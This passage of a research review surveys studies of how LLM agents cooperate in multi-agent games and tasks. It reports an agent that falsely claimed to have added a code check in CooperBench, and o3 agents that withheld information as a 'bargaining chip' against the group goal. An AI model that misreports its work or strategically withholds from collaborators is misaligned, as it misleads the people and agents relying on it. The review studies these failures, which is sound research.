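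To separate skill from willingness, Yadav and colleagues let software take over one side of the exchange. In one condition it sent all the right requests, and the agents had to answer them. In the other it answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to do the asking. The table gives finished tasks as a share of the 204:

| Model | Agents ask and answer | Software asks | Software answers |
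|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Groups of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini agents finished over 90% of the possible tasks when software answered their requests, but under 20% when software made the requests and the agents had to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understand the goal and withhold information anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared information readily but were bad at asking for it.

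The case is strongest for o3. A keyword search of the agents' private notes found plans to withhold information, use it as leverage or put their own tasks first in 39.3% of o3's notes. One of these notes called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Such plans appeared in 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

For o3-mini it was only 0.1%, even though its groups finished just 27 tasks on average in the runs searched. Its groups also did much worse when software sent the right requests than when the agents had to think of them, which is odd if withholding is the only problem. Perhaps the agents couldn't cope with so many requests. Software that answers for the agents also gives them less to do, so a model that struggles to do several things at once could look unwilling.

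Interpretation alone probably doesn't explain o3's bargaining. An agent could take "cooperate" to mean fair trade, especially since the prompt listed what every agent had earned, but explicit rules should then have helped more than they did. When Yadav and colleagues added such rules, including one to send information to agents who requested it, o3 groups still finished only 62.8 tasks, closing about a sixth of the gap to 204 (original arithmetic). A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, raised the total to 100.

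The rules raised GPT-5-mini's output from 78.7 tasks to 156.8, whereas the bonus raised it to 137.3. Its agents may well have been unsure what the goal required. The label "withholds information" could therefore describe unwillingness in one model and a different understanding of the task in another.

### Factions that follow a label

Agents in a mixed group may also behave differently because of what the prompt tells them about each other. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) varied this information in groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents. The agents ran on up to five open-weight models (Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, Qwen3.6-35B and GLM-4.7-Flash).

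The groups played two games in which they only had to reach a common decision. In Leader Election, a group succeeds when one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove members one at a time until only a few remain. Each round, every agent votes and sends its vote, with a short message, to two others of its choice. The group wins or loses together, so no agent gains by favouring its own model family.

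Del Giudice and colleagues use "factionalism" to mean that agents form groups along identity lines. They measure agreement by how often a recipient's next vote matches the vote it has just received. A group counts as factional only if it passes two kinds of test. Agents must agree more with senders who share their label than with other senders, and a clustering algorithm that sees the pattern of agreement but not the labels must find clusters that correspond to the labels. They measure this correspondence with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 when they coincide.

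The decisive condition shuffled the labels while each agent kept its model, so that a Qwen agent might appear to everyone, itself included, as a Gemma. These are the alignment scores for groups of 12 with three agents from each of four families:

| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True family | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| True family | True family | 0.31 | 0.62 |
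| Shuffled | Label shown | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled | True family | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In these two games, all 24 experiments with family labels, true or shuffled, met the test for factionalism, and none of the 12 without labels did. When the labels were shuffled, the true families met the test in only two cases, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those sizes, a shuffle that gives every agent a false label must put one whole family under the same label, so label and family overlap.

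Colours worked as well as family names. When the colours were shuffled in Exclusion, again for 12 agents in equal families, the clusters scored 0.75 against the colours and −0.01 against the true families. The models' reputations therefore can't be the main cause.

The factions made groups less likely to succeed. With 12 agents, groups that saw true labels succeeded 86% as often as unlabelled groups in Leader Election and 61% as often in Exclusion.

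A mixed group that splits along family lines may therefore be reacting to names rather than disagreeing about the goal. In the unlabelled groups, agents from up to five families had the same instructions and did not split by family. But the measure covers only whose votes agents follow, so families could still differ in other ways, such as how quickly they compromise.

It is also unclear why the labels had this effect. When the candidates are otherwise similar, a shared label may be the only thing that stands out, so agents may have used it as a focal point, even though it pointed each faction towards different candidates. Agents always saw their own label along with everyone else's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an agent's own identity from the effect of its partners' identities. Showing agents only their partners' labels would help separate the two.

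### How similar is the partner?

A stronger claim about a partner is that it will probably make the same choice. GPT-5.2 played the cat-and-dog game differently when told that its partner was an identical copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested degrees of similarity by asking nine models to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and giving each a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the players were.

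When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

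These models may have had the same goal. Another model labelled their reasoning, and found that the agent's own payoff was an important consideration for every model, while the players' combined welfare hardly came up. They differed in what they thought the score implied about the partner. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that cares only about its own points should then act as follows (original arithmetic):

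| What the agent assumes about its partner | When it should cooperate |
|---|---|
| The partner decides independently | Never |
| The partner matches its choice with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise defects | Above 50% |
| The partner matches its choice with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise does the opposite | Above 75% |

Kundu and colleagues found examples of all three assumptions in the models' reasoning, so agents with the same goal and equally good arithmetic could make different choices at a score of 60%. Philosophers disagree about the first assumption too. Under causal decision theory, an agent should ignore a correlation that its choice doesn't cause, while under evidential decision theory it should take the correlation into account.

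The models weren't always careful about what the score meant. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when the prompt said a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Merely mentioning similarity may suggest to an agent that cooperation is appropriate, whatever it believes about its partner. Claude's strange drop at high scores also disappeared when the prompt named the source of the score.

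Agents' beliefs about their partners could produce a cross-play gap even if every model family interpreted the goal the same way. If agents know or guess which model their partner runs on, two copies may cooperate because they expect to choose alike, while a mixed pair has less reason to. To rule this out, experimenters could use scripted partners and tell each agent exactly what its partner will do. Any remaining difference between two models could not come from different predictions about the partner.

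### Is the family the right unit?

Comparisons between families assume that models in one family behave more like each other than like models from other families. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* by looking at hedging, which means softening a claim with phrases such as "perhaps" or "it seems". One model replied to a forum post, and a second model then replied to both the post and the first reply. Every pair received the same posts, so the researchers could change the first model and see how the second responded.

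The paper's main comparison used four versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had the same base but different post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One was Meta's own, two came from the Tülu 3 project, and DeepSeek trained the last, R1-Distill, to reason like its R1 model. R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself, but in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. The paper calls this difference of 18.22 percentage points an 18% shift. It was larger than any hedging gap between families in a controlled set of four similar-sized models from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek.

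The result depends heavily on R1-Distill. The hedging rates of the other three Llama versions varied by only six to eight points depending on the partner (calculated from the published rates). A panel of Meta's Llama, a Tülu model and R1-Distill was about seven times as varied in style as a panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When Zhang and colleagues replaced R1-Distill with a second Tülu model, the all-Llama panel became much less varied than the mixed-family one.

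R1-Distill is also an awkward example of a difference within a family. It has a Llama base, but DeepSeek trained and released it, so it would count as a DeepSeek model if models were grouped by developer. A smaller test avoids this problem by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Their hedging differed by 6 to 7 points when they replied to the same messages.

Hedging also has little to do with goals. The agents had no objective beyond replying, and the researchers counted a reply as hedged if it contained any of 18 words or phrases. On the Llama replies, this measure agreed only moderately with a language model's judgement (kappa = 0.38). The study is better evidence about how to choose models than about how they interpret instructions. An experimenter who finds that "Llama" and "Qwen" interpret a goal differently should repeat the test with at least two versions of each before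 attributing the difference to model family.

### When different families give the same answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that even models from different developers give similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, and the answers reportedly fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

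In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. In some of the original study's data, from 43 open-weight models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the models strongly favoured the same idea. Two answers drawn at random from the newer set would both include a river about 65% of the time (original arithmetic).

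Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also question how the original paper measured similarity. It converted answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But 20% to 32% of answer pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt also passed that threshold. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the models are unusually alike, which we can't tell without people's answers to the same prompts.

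Two models that use the same metaphor may still differ on what serves a group. The finding matters here mainly because a group drawn from five model families may contain fewer than five interpretations. If a mixed group does as well as single-model groups, its members may have worked together despite interpreting the objective differently, or they may have interpreted it the same way. Measuring each family's choices separately before mixing the families, as in the invoice example, would distinguish these cases.

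### The same total from different rules

Similar results can also come from different behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In one version, 625 agents on a grid each played with four neighbours, choosing one action per round for all four. With each neighbour, an agent earned 7 units if both cooperated, 10 if it defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise.

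The researchers tested nine open-weight models, one at a time. The models cooperated at markedly different rates, and Llama 4 came closest to the human average. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. On the grid, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and Llama agents 29.1%, so the match was only rough.

Individually, people and Llama agents were less alike. Cooperation rates varied more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among the Llama agents. After defecting, people and Llama agents on the grid also reacted in opposite directions to having more cooperative neighbours. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, some measures came closer to the human data, but the difference in how players responded to their neighbours remained.

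This comparison is between people and a model, but two model families could differ in the same way. A population in which everyone cooperates 30% of the time has the same average as one in which 30% of agents always cooperate and the rest never do. If agents from the two populations are mixed, they may react to one another in ways that could not be predicted from either average. Showing both models the same history of moves and comparing what each does next, as Willis and colleagues did with their behavioural fingerprints, reveals a difference in rules, but that difference could still come from disposition as easily as from interpretation.

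### An experiment that would isolate interpretation

To isolate interpretation, an experiment would have to vary the wording of the goal while controlling for the other explanations. For example, suppose two model families in the invented fishery from the start of this report behave differently when the prompt tells them to act in the group's interest.

The experimenter would ask each agent to state the objective in its own words before it starts to fish. Asking it to choose between outcomes would reveal more than a paraphrase. For instance, the experimenter could ask whether catching 600 tons and leaving the lake full serves the group better than catching 650 tons and leaving it empty. A separate copy of the agent should answer, so that the question doesn't influence play. None of the experiments described here did quite this. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues came closest when they asked three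 models to judge the same answers against OpenAI's specification.

A comprehension check would then show whether both models can work out how much each boat can safely take. Piatti and colleagues asked separate questions of this kind, and Davidson and colleagues had each model solve a maze alone before it worked with a partner. Yadav and colleagues used automation for a similar purpose.

Next, the experimenter would paraphrase the prompt in several ways. A gap that changes with the wording probably comes from interpretation, while one that stays the same suggests a difference in disposition, as with the stable altruist and egoist types in the simulated city. Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude, and Li and colleagues used three versions of their prompt, although not all of these meant exactly the same thing.

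The most informative step is to replace the words with an explicit payoff function, such as "your score is the total catch of all five boats over twelve months". Suppose that in a 60-ton lake one family catches 6 tons and the other 30 under the original words, but 0 and 4 under the formula. The gap falls from 24 tons to 4, so about 20 tons of it came from the wording. In a mixed group, the same subtraction works for the cross-play gap:

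part due to interpretation ≈ gap with the words − gap with the formula

This is only an estimate, because a formula may also make the arithmetic easier or remind a model of a textbook game. Testing a formula for each plausible reading would help. If one family played the same way under the original words as under the total-catch formula, and the other played the same way under the original words as under a formula that rewards equal shares, the experimenter would know how their interpretations differed.

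Finally, the experimenter would swap the models between boats, keeping each boat's name, role and label the same. This would show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the boat's description, because only behaviour that comes from the model would move with it. Del Giudice and colleagues separated these two causes by shuffling labels among fixed models, and Roytburg and Ippolito did so by rotating models among personas.

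None of these studies took all five steps. Huynh and colleagues took several in their collective-risk game: they checked comprehension, tried a neutral wording and told agents that only their own final payoff mattered. Their figures allow the subtraction for single-model groups. With no risk of catastrophe, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 20.9 units more than GPT-5.6 Luna under the basic prompt, but only 0.1 more when the prompt stated the goal. Nearly all of that gap apparently came from how Claude understood an incomplete instruction. Grok 4.20, however, contributed about 37 units under both prompts, so its difference from Luna must have another cause. Huynh and colleagues ran their mixed groups only with the basic prompt, so the subtraction isn't yet possible for those groups.

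## Can clearer instructions or communication close the gap?

In the collective-risk game, telling agents that only their own payoff mattered almost eliminated the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna when there was no risk of catastrophe. A clearer goal can therefore remove most of a large difference between models. It wouldn't help in the cat-and-dog game, because the players already know they want a high joint score but don't know how the other will interpret the light. Someone can set an interpretation for them in advance, they can agree on one themselves, or they can play in a way that doesn't depend on how the other interprets it.

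### A definition for every prompt

Hayler and colleagues tried to get agents to coordinate without a code. They imagine that independent developers, who can't share their agents' strategies, could still agree to put the same few sentences, called the coordination-friendly definition, in every agent's prompt. The definition has to be general, since the developers don't know what tasks their agents will face, and simple enough to work with any agent software.

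The hand-written version says that an action is not coordination-friendly if it relies on an arbitrary convention. Agents should avoid an action if a different signalling code would have worked just as well, or if the players are in symmetrical positions and could swap roles. It also says that most actions rely on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether a particular convention is arbitrary or essential. In the cat-and-dog game, "light on means cat" fails the first check because "light on means dog" would work equally well. Removing the wall passes because it needs no code.

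Text agents followed this advice consistently. With the definition in their prompts, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored the safe 5 points in every game. Without it, mixed pairs had averaged 2.9. The definition therefore closed the cross-play gap in this game, but it also lowered the scores of DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 with their own copies, which had averaged more than 5. It raised GPT-5 mini's average at high reasoning effort from 0.9 to 4.9.

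Hayler and colleagues also tried replacing the definition with worked examples of good play from three other games. In one of these, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the safe option plays much the same role as removing the wall. Mixed pairs then averaged 4.8 points (original arithmetic), but individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7. With only five games per pairing, Hayler and colleagues can't tell whether the examples helped.

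### Fewer failures, but often fewer points

The wider test covered nine tasks and paired each model with its own copy. Failures became less frequent in six tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The table shows six of the tasks, with the figure before the definition first and the figure after it second:

| Task | Grok failures | Grok average score | GPT-5.2 failures | GPT-5.2 average score |
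|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.8 → 5.0 | 9% → 0% | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.4 → 8.2 | 10% → 18% | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.8 → 7.8 | 20% → 13% | 7.9 → 7.2 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |

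The definition looks better when judged by failure counts than by scores. GPT-5.2's average score rose in three of the nine tasks and fell in the other six, although several of these changes are small enough to be noise.

The main problem appears in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where players have ten rounds to develop a code. Without the definition they usually developed one, but with it they revealed the answer in every round, which guarantees 50 of the 100 points and rules out the rest. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it better than relying on fragile codes that can fail catastrophically. That is probably right for two driverless cars, but less obviously right in a game where Grok was already averaging 96 points.

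In Brittle Bridge, one player must cross before the other or the bridge collapses. Either could go first, so choosing a leader is the kind of role assignment that the definition discourages. Given the definition, Grok agents each waited for the other to cross. Their failures doubled, but their average score improved enormously because a standoff loses one point per turn and a collapse loses 1,000. The definition's distinction between arbitrary and essential conventions doesn't help here, since the choice of leader is both.

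Agents that write programs gained less. When different models wrote the two programs, the definition raised the average in the cat-and-dog game from −0.5 to 4.5. In Ad-Hoc Conventions it rose from 25 to 36, still well below the 50 the players could have guaranteed. In Tiny Hanabi the average hardly changed, and in three other tasks it fell. Hayler and colleagues found that the models changed their programs in response to the definition, but seldom handled unusual situations properly.

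In the Semantic Selection Game, the definition led programs to consistently choose the higher-paying lever over the one with the red arrow. This improvement is hard to explain because the definition doesn't cover how to weigh payoffs against labels.

### Evolving a better text

Hayler and colleagues refined their definition using an evolutionary search, in which GPT-5.4 proposed new definitions and Grok 4.1 Fast supplied the programs for testing them. The search used only two tasks, "Cat and Dog" and "Brittle Bridge".

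To score a candidate definition, they started with programs that Grok had written without seeing any definition. A language model critic checked each program against the candidate and rewrote it up to four times if it didn't comply. The candidate's score was the average result when these separately written programs played one another. Keeping the definition out of the first stage made the programs more varied.

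The search began with five one-sentence definitions and ran for 20 steps:

1. The software picked a parent at random from the definitions that no rival matched on both tasks and beat on at least one.
2. GPT-5.4 added, removed or changed one point in the parent, or occasionally started afresh.
3. The new version and its parent faced the same ten starting programs on one task, and the software discarded the new version unless it did better.
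4. A version that passed went through a fuller test, with 15 programs on each task, and stayed in the pool if no rival dominated it.

At the end, the researchers chose the surviving definition with the best average across the two tasks. They found that variety among the proposals mattered a great deal. Showing GPT-5.4 examples of failed coordination did not help, because the model tended to produce definitions that fitted those failures too closely.

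The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and doesn't mention conventions or roles. It instructs agents to prefer actions that would make sense if the partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses a particular unstated reason.

This definition improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play as a text agent more than the hand-written definition did, even though the search had used only programs. It also brought modest gains when programs by different models played together, including models that weren't used in the search. But it didn't generally help programs that the same model had written on separate occasions, and neither definition raised text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues suspect that two training tasks were too few.

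### The definition is also open to interpretation

A coordination-friendly definition is also written in natural language, so models could read it differently, just as they read "altruistic" or "the group's interest" differently. An agent has to decide what counts as arbitrary, and its partner may decide differently.

The text agents' perfect record in the cat-and-dog game suggests that this needn't happen. The evolved definition also helped other models, which is mildly reassuring. The search selected it only for its effect on Grok's programs, so if other models had understood it quite differently, we would have little reason to expect it to help them. The gains were modest, though. The developers of several models could run the same search and score each definition by cross-play between their models.

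The program-writing agents did split over the hand-written definition. Each model wrote six programs per task, and Hayler and colleagues published the average score when one program played both roles. In the cat-and-dog game, a program that always removes the wall scores 5 with itself and one with a consistent light code scores 10. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the equivalent scores are 8 and 10. The published averages and standard errors match these numbers of programs that still used a code despite the definition (original arithmetic):

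| Model | Cat and Dog | Tiny Hanabi Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Gemini and DeepSeek apparently treated the usual code (A for card 1, C for card 2) as arbitrary and dropped it, while Claude and Grok mostly kept it. Either reading is defensible, because the code fails the definition's first check, but nearly every program had already used it without discussion.

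The split lowered the average score of programs by different models from 9.5, when almost all of them used the code, to 7.1 with the definition. If every program had played safe, they would have averaged 8. So the definition, which was supposed to prevent incompatible choices, led to lower scores here than if all the models had ignored it or all had read it strictly. Some of the loss may come from poor coding, because a program that plays safe when it moves first can still respond well to a partner that signals. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that always chose the safe option when it moved first but could read A as 1 and C as 2 when it moved second.

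### Appealing to human culture

Avoiding conventions isn't possible when every option is arbitrary, as when two players must pick the same item from a list. Aharon and colleagues instead tried to direct their models towards the same focal point. They added one of three instructions to the multiple-choice questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham:

- The "saliency" prompt told the model to choose the option that would stand out most to people.
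- The "all-features" prompt told it to consider several ways in which an option can stand out, such as being unique, central or extreme.
- The "culture" prompt told it to choose the option with the most cultural relevance to people.

The first two had little effect. The third markedly improved coordination across seven Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss models, which then matched or beat people on both sets of questions. These models come from three developers, so the result is directly relevant to mixed groups.

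A likely reason is that the culture prompt narrows the choice. A model that considers uniqueness, centrality and extremeness may find a different candidate for each, and so may its partner. The phrase "stands out to people" doesn't specify how an option should stand out. Cultural relevance points to Saturday night in a list of times, and models trained on similar text will probably agree on that. The culture prompt would help much less with a choice between a square and a circle.

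In the game where two players divide discs on a board, the saliency prompt did raise the average total for gpt-oss-20b and its human partner from about 47 points to 51, although the model's own share fell. The all-features prompt lowered the total to about 37 (totals calculated for this report). The main comparison also used older open-weight models, so newer models may not need the same help.

### Five philosophers and a rule

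Another option is to choose an arbitrary convention and announce it, rather than find a natural one. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a standard problem in computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds one fork and none can eat, so the group is deadlocked.

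The standard prompt told agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, but not how to do so. When all five agents acted at once, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.2. Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, perhaps because they were less likely to all make the same move.

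Hasan and BusiReddyGari then numbered the philosophers and told the Gemini agents that even-numbered philosophers pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Deadlocks fell from 90% to zero in 20 runs. The coordination-friendly definition would exclude this convention, since "even" and "odd" could be swapped, but it works because every agent receives it.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the rule as one extra paragraph, but in the published prompt it replaces the paragraph about the goal, so the agents no longer had to work out what "fair" or "coordinate" required. In effect, the rule also put some parts of the original goal ahead of others. Agents that followed it ate more than those that used any other remedy the researchers tried with five philosophers, but they shared their meals less equally. They scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.69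 for agents that negotiated in three rounds of messages.

A vaguer suggestion to sometimes wait a turn or two before picking up a fork also prevented deadlock in every run, but the group ate less than half as much as under the numbered rule. Telling agents to predict what their neighbours would do cut deadlocks to 5%.

Every agent in these tests ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 20 runs per remedy, observing no deadlocks is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%. A numbered rule leaves little room for interpretation, so it may well work in a mixed group, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari didn't test that.

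Their results with another remedy are a reason for caution, because a change that solves the problem for one model may do nothing for another. When philosophers took turns instead of acting all at once, deadlocks disappeared for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. But groups of Claude Opus 4.5 agents still failed in 60% of runs, mostly because they kept waiting until time ran out.

### When messages help

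Agents that share a goal can choose a convention for themselves if they can talk first. In the cat-and-dog game, a single message, "on means cat", would let the pair score 10 instead of the safe 5, and Alice would have no reason to lie. In the Stag Hunt, nearly all agents in mixed groups cooperated once they could say "stag".

With one round of messages, Gemini's philosophers deadlocked in 87% of runs, about as often as with no messages. Three rounds eliminated deadlock. One round probably helps more in the Stag Hunt because the hunters all need to do the same thing and can announce the obvious choice at once, while the philosophers need to do different things. If all five philosophers announce that they will take the left fork, they can see the conflict but need another round to resolve it. Three rounds also required four to five times as many calls to the model, and agents did what they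 had said they would only 76% of the time.

According to *DICE*, multi-agent systems often specify what information agents share but not which convention they should select. On long tasks, agents can also agree on a convention for one part of the work but never discuss another part.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. Neither could see the other's instructions or work, but they could message each other at any time. Afterwards, software merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

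Messages made no statistically significant difference to success for any of the five models, although agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on them. They did reduce merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. This is a correlation, but it held at almost every level of difficulty.

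Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to work from agreement about what to build. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of code but never discussed what values their code should use, and the result failed. Similarly, two agents in the invoice example can agree on who sorts which half of the pile and still sort by different dates, because neither realises there is anything to discuss.

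Agents also made poor use of what they had been told. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to agents that knew their partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. Another 32% involved broken or unverifiable promises. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see its work, so it couldn't tell.

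These pairs also ran on a single model, so the shortfall results from dividing the work and is not a cross-play gap. It does show that even two copies of a model can communicate and still hold incompatible assumptions. The successful pairs tended to make specific commitments. An agent would name the exact lines it would edit, or offer two complete plans and ask its partner to choose one.

Conflicting interests make messages less reliable. A fisher that plans to take 30 tons benefits if the others believe its promise to take 10. In Yao and colleagues' negotiation game, messages clearly helped, but agreements weren't binding and agents sometimes abandoned them.

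### What each remedy requires

Which of these remedies someone can use depends on which agents they control. A developer whose agent will interact with unfamiliar agents can change only that agent's prompt or training. A platform operator can give every agent the same rule, number the agents, or make them take turns. The operator can also hide provider labels so that agents don't form factions based on them.

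| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination-friendly definition | Developers who agree on a text | Agents may become too cautious, or disagree about what is arbitrary |
| Appeal to human culture | Developers who agree on a text, and options with cultural meaning | No help when the options are abstract |
| Several rounds of messages | A channel, and time to use it before acting | Agents may break promises or fail to notice what they need to discuss |
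| Stated rule | Control of every agent's prompt, and knowledge of the task | No help in situations that the rule doesn't cover |

A developer can sometimes benefit without agreement from other developers. An agent that removes the wall as Alice gets 5 points with any partner that guesses the animal it sees, whether or not the partner has read the definition. In Brittle Bridge, however, an agent that refuses to choose a role still depends on its partner to take the lead.

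A communication channel and a shared definition also partly conflict. Agents that can talk should be willing to adopt arbitrary codes, because they can check that the other has understood, but the hand-written definition discourages such codes. A better definition might allow a convention once both agents have confirmed it. This would also cover the ten-round game, where the players can see from earlier rounds whether a code is working.

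The agents in the invented fishery can't learn from any of these remedies whose interests count. The coordination-friendly definition might make an agent more cautious about how the other boats will respond, and the agents might learn from messages that one of them wants equal shares while another wants the largest total catch. But they can't learn from each other which of these the user meant. One of them has to ask the user, or the user has to write a more precise goal.
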